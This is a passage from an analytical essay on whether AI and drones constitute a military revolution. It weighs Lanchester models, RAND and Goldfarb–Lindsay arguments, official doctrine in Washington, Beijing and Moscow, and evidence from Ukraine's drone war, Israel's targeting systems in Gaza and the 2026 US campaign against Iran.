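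The drones also win only narrowly under the square law, because fighters ten times as effective, rather than nine, would roughly break even. The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51. The RAND team considers this close to the largest advantage one side can achieve against a sophisticated rival. But a cheap drone might be further behind a modern fighter than the P-51 was behind the Me 262. American pilots also beat the jets partly by waiting near the jets' airfields and attacking during takeoff or landing, a tactic that neither equation includes.

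The cost figures favor the drones more. At RAND's price ratio, 950 drones would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 crewed fighters, and the price of those fighters would buy 1,410 drones. With equal spending, each fighter would have to be about 22 times as effective as a drone for the two forces to be evenly matched under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law.

Real air battles do not clearly follow the square law. Ian Johnson and Niall MacKay fitted Lanchester's equations to daily losses in the Battle of Britain and found no support for the square law. Drones could follow it more closely than the pilots of 1940 did, because software can divide targets among hundreds of aircraft, but they need working sensors and radio links to do so. An enemy who jams the links would push the battle back toward separate duels. Fighters with longer-range missiles could also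 attack the edge of a swarm and leave. The cost argument for mass is good, but the case for mass also depends on keeping the swarm connected, much as Owens and Cebrowski's plans depended on their networks.

Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place, and that drone swarms can restore the offense, but only if a military has a clear operational concept for using them.

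### Hiding from better sensors

Burdette and colleagues expect less dramatic results in the RAND report's other three contests. They think AI will help those who hide as well as those who search. A military could use "fog of war machines", their term for software that directs decoys, generates false radio traffic and times troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. One of their reasons is that combining reports from many sensors into one accurate picture is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know of no method that solves every case quickly. But NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst cases, and an approximate answer may be good enough to aim a missile. Their other, more convincing reason is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyze information it does not have.

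Missing information also explains why they expect neither one all-powerful AI general nor swarms that decide everything for themselves. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. Mission command, in which senior officers set a goal and subordinates decide how to reach it, deals with this problem whether the officers are people or machines. In cyberspace, the authors expect AI to help defenders more than attackers by finding flaws in software before anyone installs it, though attackers could also turn a defender's AI systems against it. An article in War on the Rocks also predicts that AI will thicken the fog of war, and recalls a complaint that network-centric warfare had replaced that fog with a "fog of systems".

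### Cheap prediction, scarce data

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made the best-known case against the idea that AI will replace people in war. They set it out first in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), then at greater length in *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, Winter 2021/22).

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters, such as how many civilian deaths a target could justify. Machine learning makes prediction easier. When a product gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. They therefore expect easier prediction to raise the value of good data and human judgment,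 both of which are scarce in war.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast varies by task. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can take over much of it. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but difficult goals, so people and machines should work together. Strategy and command have neither good data nor clear goals, so people should keep doing them. Clear goals with poor data are dangerous because a machine will carry out its instructions against the wrong target. An intelligent enemy will try to create that situation by poisoning data, inventing tactics that the machine has never seen or choosing positions that make an attack morally controversial. Goldfarb and Lindsay think wars could become longer and less decisive as a result.

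They described AI as a set of tools for statistical prediction and saw little progress toward automating the human mind, but by 2026 general-purpose models could write plans, interpret instructions and carry out long tasks on their own. CNAS (2026) expects militaries to adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations. General-purpose models can handle many unfamiliar problems without a new set of labeled examples, and they can weigh competing goals in ways the systems of 2020 could not. Prediction and judgment are now harder to separate, because a model can predict what a careful commander would decide.

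Their argument about data has held up better. A more capable model can draw more from a blurred image or a few intercepted messages, but it still can't find a tank that no sensor has detected. RAND's analysis identifies the same limit, even though it assumes far more powerful AI than Goldfarb and Lindsay did. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, adds that secrecy rules, legal limits and enemy deception keep useful data out of the system even when someone has collected it.

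Whether machines can make good military judgments is now mostly a question of reliability. Language models are probably not yet suited to planning large operations or running a staff on their own, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine that draws on experiments at the Army War College. Better models could change that. A separate question is who has the right to decide what is worth killing and dying for. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider that a matter of political and moral values, and greater intelligence does not give a machine the authority to settle it.

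Their conclusion that people will matter more is also compatible with a revolution. They expect bigger headquarters, better-educated troops, and junior soldiers who can question a machine's prediction and reprogram the machine under fire. These would be large organizational changes, and organizational adaptation is Krepinevich's fourth element of a revolution.

Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that even if AI made armies much stronger, advanced AI weapons may not help rival governments agree about who is stronger or more determined. In the standard bargaining model of war, governments fight when they disagree about this, even though both would do better to make a deal. A government that depends on surprise cannot show its weapons without giving the other side a chance to prepare. Sending robots also puts few lives at risk, so an opponent may conclude that the sender is unwilling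 to suffer for its aims. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to respond with more terrorism against civilians.

### Is AI a weapon or more like an engine?

Horowitz calls AI an enabler, a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and doubts that it is comparable to a single weapon. Black (2025), in *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, also compares AI to the engine. Engines made tanks, trucks and warplanes possible, but historians date the revolution to when armies organized themselves around those machines. AI might similarly contribute to several military revolutions, or it might improve logistics and maintenance everywhere without causing one.

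Who benefits from a military innovation depends on what Horowitz calls adoption capacity, the money and organizational change that a military needs to take it up. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few navies have ever operated them well. An innovation that is cheap but requires an organization to change its habits can favor newcomers, because established forces have more to give up. In 2018 Horowitz argued that if companies drove progress in AI, it would spread quickly and any country's lead would be short, while military systems with no commercial use would spread more slowly. Part of this forecast looks right. Companies do lead AI development, and Scharre (2026) writes that drones and AI are now reducing the United States' advantage over weaker opponents. But buying access to a model is easier than reorganizing an army around it. Steckler (2026) identifies eight bottlenecks in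 *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*.

In 2022 Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, applied Krepinevich's four elements to AI and concluded that the revolution had not yet arrived. The technology was advancing, but militaries had not developed the concepts and organizations to go with it. This was a fair assessment at the time, but it predates the wide use of large language models and describes only the situation in 2022.

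In an extract from *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre explains why such early assessments can mislead. In 1913, ten years after the first powered flight, armies used airplanes mainly for reconnaissance, and nothing about them suggested the bomber fleets of the Second World War. The comparison is a good reason for humility about forecasts, but it does not show that AI will follow the same path. Someone in 1913 could have made the same argument about airships, which did not become as important as airplanes.

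### Official views in Washington, Beijing and Moscow

American officials have mostly sided with those who believe AI will revolutionize war, while promising to keep people in command. Robert Work, deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, promoted a Third Offset strategy. An offset is a technological advantage that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers, as nuclear weapons did in the 1950s and precision weapons and stealth did from the 1970s. The third would come from AI and autonomy, mainly by pairing machines with people. In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone video.

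Work then became vice chair of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created. In its 2021 final report, quoted in SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), the commission warned that the United States would defeat advanced opponents "only if it accelerates adoption" of AI in sensors, command systems, weapons and logistics. Even so, the commission expected many military uses of AI to complement people, and it wanted mission command to remain the standard for the foreseeable future.

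The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more emphasis on speed. Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems. The strategy includes Swarm Forge, a project in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting, and another project to build AI agents for planning and battle management. Swarm Forge at least addresses Krepinevich's third element, operational innovation. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) recounts how the department's demand for models without guardrails led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, whose chief executive had warned against weapons that choose whom to kill.

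China's military calls the form of war it expects AI to bring "intelligentized warfare". In its scheme, mechanized forces gave way to "informatized" ones built around networks, and intelligentized forces come next. A 2019 Chinese defense white paper said intelligent war was on the horizon. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania took Chinese military writings on the subject seriously and saw in them an attempt to overtake the United States, not just catch up. Later readers noticed more doubt in the Chinese sources. Sam Bresnick, who reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 study, found experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders might not trust. RAND (2026) examined more than 100 articles published in Chinese military-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025 to see where the effort was heading and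 what difficulties it faced.

Such articles are better evidence of what Chinese officers hope for and worry about than of what their forces can do. Goldfarb and Lindsay asked in 2020 whether the Chinese military had the technical skill, flexibility and experience to make AI work in wartime. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so we still don't know whether its military has enough experience.

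Russian theorists continue the Soviet tradition more directly. From the 1990s the retired general Vladimir Slipchenko argued that "noncontact" wars, fought with long-range precision weapons, would replace battles between massed ground forces. Later Russian writers have treated AI largely as a way to make the old reconnaissance-strike complex faster, with software that recognizes targets and matches them to weapons. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. But Russia depends heavily on foreign chips, which Western sanctions have made harder to get, so its industry again struggles to build what its theorists propose.

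## What have the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran shown?

Cheap drones changed the fighting in Ukraine before many of them carried any AI. In Gaza and Iran, AI mainly helped air forces choose bombing targets faster. The effects of drones are easy to mistake for effects of AI, because both spread in the same years and sometimes in the same weapon.

### Ukraine's drones, with and without AI

By early 2026 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) reports that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's personnel and inflict more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* (Euromaidan Press) gave an earlier estimate of 70 percent. Because both figures are shares of casualties, they show that drones overtook artillery, but not whether soldiers were dying faster than before.

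The usual weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using video from its camera. Most cost less than $1,000, and Ukraine reportedly built and used about four million drones of all kinds in 2025. Few drones had AI at first. Of the nearly two million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only 10,000 (about 0.5%) definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The military reportedly wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have it. Ukraine therefore achieved precise mass mostly with cheap parts and human pilots.

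AI has helped most against jamming. An FPV drone normally depends on a radio link, which a jammer drowns out with noise on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 meters, so a pilot often loses control in the last seconds of an attack. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

With last-stage guidance, a small computer on the drone steers it through the final seconds of flight. The pilot finds the target on the screen and locks on while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. One algorithm then follows the target in the camera's picture while another steers, so the drone no longer needs the radio. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this works in a widely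 used kit called VGI-9.

| Stage of the attack | Who or what controls the drone |
|---|---|
| Launch and flight to the area | Pilot |
| Crossing a jammed stretch on the way | Software holds height, speed and direction after the pilot switches it on |
| Finding and confirming the target | Pilot |
| Final approach | Software |
| Aiming at a weak spot | Pilot, if the radio still works |

CSIS found that AI guidance raised the rate at which drones reached their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The best pilots gained less, because they already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time without it. The research drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment, so the figures are rougher than results from a controlled trial. A guided drone that reaches a tank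 may not destroy it, because guided drones often miss the tank's most vulnerable parts.

Ukraine's long-range drones use a different kind of AI. They compare what their cameras see with stored satellite images to navigate without GPS through a belt of jamming about 60 kilometers wide along the Russian border. Cruise missiles have used similar methods for decades, but Ukraine can now put them on much cheaper aircraft. But operators of the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit many Russian oil refineries, still mostly steer the final approach themselves.

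In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people controlled remotely. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that every unmanned system in the war still needed at least one pilot, and Ukraine had trained more than 50,000 drone pilots the year before. Small onboard computers have trouble telling a working vehicle from a wreck, or a soldier from a civilian. Both armies can also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that trail a fiber-optic cable back to the pilot.

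### Is the fighting in Ukraine new?

Zagorodnyuk, who was Ukraine's defense minister in 2019 and 2020, argues that the war in Ukraine meets the criteria for a revolution in military affairs. His main evidence is that older methods have stopped working. Troops who gather for an attack usually take losses before they meet the enemy, so Russia has mostly given up large formations and instead sends forward groups of a few soldiers who try to stay hidden. An air force that keeps enemy jets away may still be unable to stop drones flying a hundred meters above the ground.

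He also describes new ways of fighting. Ukraine uses drones to attack depots, headquarters and air defenses 30 to 300 kilometers behind the front. NATO would plan to use aircraft and expensive missiles for such attacks. Ukraine's Delta network combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and soldiers into a shared map. A unit can then hit a target within minutes of someone spotting it, much as advocates of network-centric warfare had hoped.

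In August 2023, Biddle (2023) rejected the idea of a revolution in *Back In the Trenches*, arguing that countermeasures had kept the results of new weapons close to those of earlier wars. Russia lost at least half of its active tanks in the first year, but he compared this with earlier losses that had not led armies to give up on tanks. Britain lost nearly all of the tanks it used at Amiens in 1918 within four days, and Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned when the year began.

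Biddle's comparison is a good answer to anyone who cites only tank losses. It is less useful for measuring the effect of drones since 2023, because an army can keep its losses down by not attacking. If commanders hold their tanks back, the loss rate may look ordinary even though the tanks can no longer do their job. Biddle could reply that armies using small, hidden, scattered groups are doing what his modern system recommends. Testing that claim would require separate loss rates for concealed and exposed troops under similar drone attack, not just drones' share of all casualties.

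In May 2025, Layton Mandle of the US Army War College made a broader case for evolution, arguing that drones had not decided the war, that countermeasures were catching up and that people still had to control the aircraft (Mandle, 2025). He cited reports that FPV drones accounted for only 10–15 percent of destroyed vehicles, and that most of their strikes hit vehicles that mines or missiles had already stopped. But he thought fully autonomous swarms could be revolutionary, because human operators would be too slow to fight them.

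Mandle's point about control still holds, but the lack of a decisive result is weaker evidence, because both armies adopted drones quickly and neither gained much over the other. The same had happened with American and Japanese aircraft carriers. Mandle also treated independent drone units as a temporary adaptation and cited plans on both sides to centralize them. Ukraine has since kept its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of its military, which looks more like a lasting reorganization.

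CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* reached a similar conclusion in February 2024, when artillery still dominated the battlefield. It found that most drones were flown manually and poorly networked, and that they mattered more for finding targets than for striking them. That was a reasonable description of the war's first eighteen months, but drones have since overtaken artillery as the main cause of casualties.

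For drones, the evidence from Ukraine supports all four elements of a revolution: new technology, millions of weapons in service, new ways of fighting and new units. It does not show the tenfold gain in effectiveness that Krepinevich's definition also requires, a requirement Zagorodnyuk's definition omits. For AI, the evidence supports the first two elements, and guidance kits are in wide use, but Ukraine built its tactics and drone units around human pilots.

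### Gaza and the supply of targets

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the Israeli military used AI in Gaza mainly to prepare air strikes. It relied on decision-support systems, software that sorts data and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. One of them, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day when Israel used it in 2021.

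That baseline is probably too low, since Israel hit more than 5,000 targets in Gaza during the 2014 war. Comparing strikes gives a smaller increase. Israel reported hitting about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the new war, roughly four times the daily rate of 2014.

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israel's Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him the scores were based on signs such as sharing a chat group with a known fighter or changing phones often. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. An internal check of several hundred names found errors in about 10 percent of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people if the sample was typical.

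One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, one reviewer could have approved the whole list in a little over 200 hours. Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force often bombed such men there. The officers said that early in the war, commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

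The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, software organized the intelligence and people approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on whether that approval was a real check. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, thinks people in that position tend to defer to the machine.

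By the officers' account, commanders, not software, decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable and how high a score made someone a target. Lavender made those choices deadlier by applying them to tens of thousands of people. A military with the same rules but no such software would have needed far more analysts to find as many targets.

Faster target production let Israel sustain a very heavy bombing campaign, which killed tens of thousands of civilians along with many militants. But most of the hostages came home through negotiated exchanges, and Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025. Israeli infantry killed Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, in a chance encounter in October 2024, after a year in which no system had located him. The war in Gaza is good evidence of new technology and new systems. It is also some evidence of reorganization, because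 the military had created a special targeting division in 2019, but the operational concept was still a bombing campaign followed by a ground invasion.

### Iran and thirteen thousand strikes

The United States used AI on a larger scale in the war that it and Israel fought against Iran from February 28 to April 8, 2026. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one screen. According to Steckler, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, had raised it to 5,000.

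American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Maven could have processed that many in less than three days at 5,000 a day, so by then the supply of processed targets no longer limited the campaign. Aircraft, munitions and commanders' approval more likely did. AI did help planners redirect aircraft in flight to new targets, which matters when the target can move.

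On the first day of the war in Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guards compound. Arquilla puts the toll at 150 people, including 120 children, and Steckler puts it at more than 175 children and teachers. Arquilla writes that AI had used data from before the school opened a decade ago, and that nobody checked the data against recent satellite images. Steckler mentions the strike when discussing human oversight but does not blame Maven for it. A formal investigation was under way when he wrote.

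Without AI, a human planner working from the same outdated record might have made the same mistake. AI's share of the blame depends on whether Maven proposed the school, whether it had newer images and failed to use them, and whether the pace left anyone time to check. Arquilla calculates that about 500 strikes a day left just under three minutes for each decision, but this assumes that one person reviewed every target in turn. A large staff can review many targets at once, though that would not have helped if they all trusted the same outdated record.

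The bombing did not secure America's aims. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reported in June that Iran's government was still in power and still had tight control of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. Iran had launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* reports that drones made up about 71 percent of Iran's recorded strikes on the Gulf states in the first week. The drones were mostly a product of cheap manufacturing, and the side with the more advanced AI struggled to stop them.

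Scharre, who wrote the Foreign Affairs essay, argues that both technologies now favor weaker states. Cheap drones need no special technology, so the United States cannot keep them to itself as it once did stealth aircraft. Defending against them is expensive, since a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone $35,000 or less. The war used up roughly half of America's Patriot interceptors. AI has also spread quickly, as Horowitz expected. Scharre estimates that Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months, so the advantage goes to whichever military learns to use them first.

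His argument about cost is convincing for now, but the gap may not last, because the Merops, a small drone that intercepts other drones, costs about $15,000. Some of his other evidence concerns older weapons, since he attributes the loss of a $300 million radar plane and the damage to five refueling aircraft to Iranian missiles, not drones. Iran's position beside the strait also gave it leverage that most weak states lack. According to a Hoover Institution analysis, conventional American airpower did far more damage to Iran's arsenal than Iran could do in return. Cheap weapons helped Iran hold out and hurt a stronger enemy, which is easier than defeating one.

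Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes without changing how America fights. The war in Iran therefore provides strong evidence of new technology and systems, but little evidence of a new operational concept or a new kind of force.

### Organizing around drones and AI

Ukraine has gone further than the United States in reorganizing. Besides creating the Unmanned Systems Forces, it lets brigades run their own workshops, where drone crews modify aircraft and pass successful changes to other units. It has cut testing and approval, which used to take one to two years, to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if a new system fails, his unit stops using it. That works for a cheap drone with a pilot but would be a dangerous way to test a weapon that chooses its own targets.

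Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the barriers to American adoption into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Several often act together, as they did in the Replicator program. The Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025, many of them Switchblade drones that cost about $100,000 each. Existing contracting rules slowed the program, a committee of the military services chose the aircraft, and units received no new doctrine for using them.

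Culture can be just as hard to change. For about a decade the Army paired Apache helicopters with an aging drone called the Shadow, which could not keep up with them. Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, while other units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. Trust is another problem. During the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

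Steckler expects a major war to lower most of these barriers, as the war in Ukraine did, but not all of them. American drone makers cannot quickly replace Chinese parts, and a factory worker in the United States earns about ten times as much as one in Ukraine. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner won the first round of a Pentagon contest for cheap drones, which had more than $1 billion in contracts at stake.

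In autumn 2026 the Pentagon began a larger reorganization. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will create its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army is also setting up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under an October 1 memo (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Under a later memo, the joint command is meant to start work by October 1, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

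These plans address organizational adaptation more directly than anything the United States did in Iran. But a central command could buy drones faster and still leave combat units unable to adapt them. Ukrainian crews can change a design within weeks, sometimes days, while American contractors often control the software and repair data that soldiers would need to do the same.
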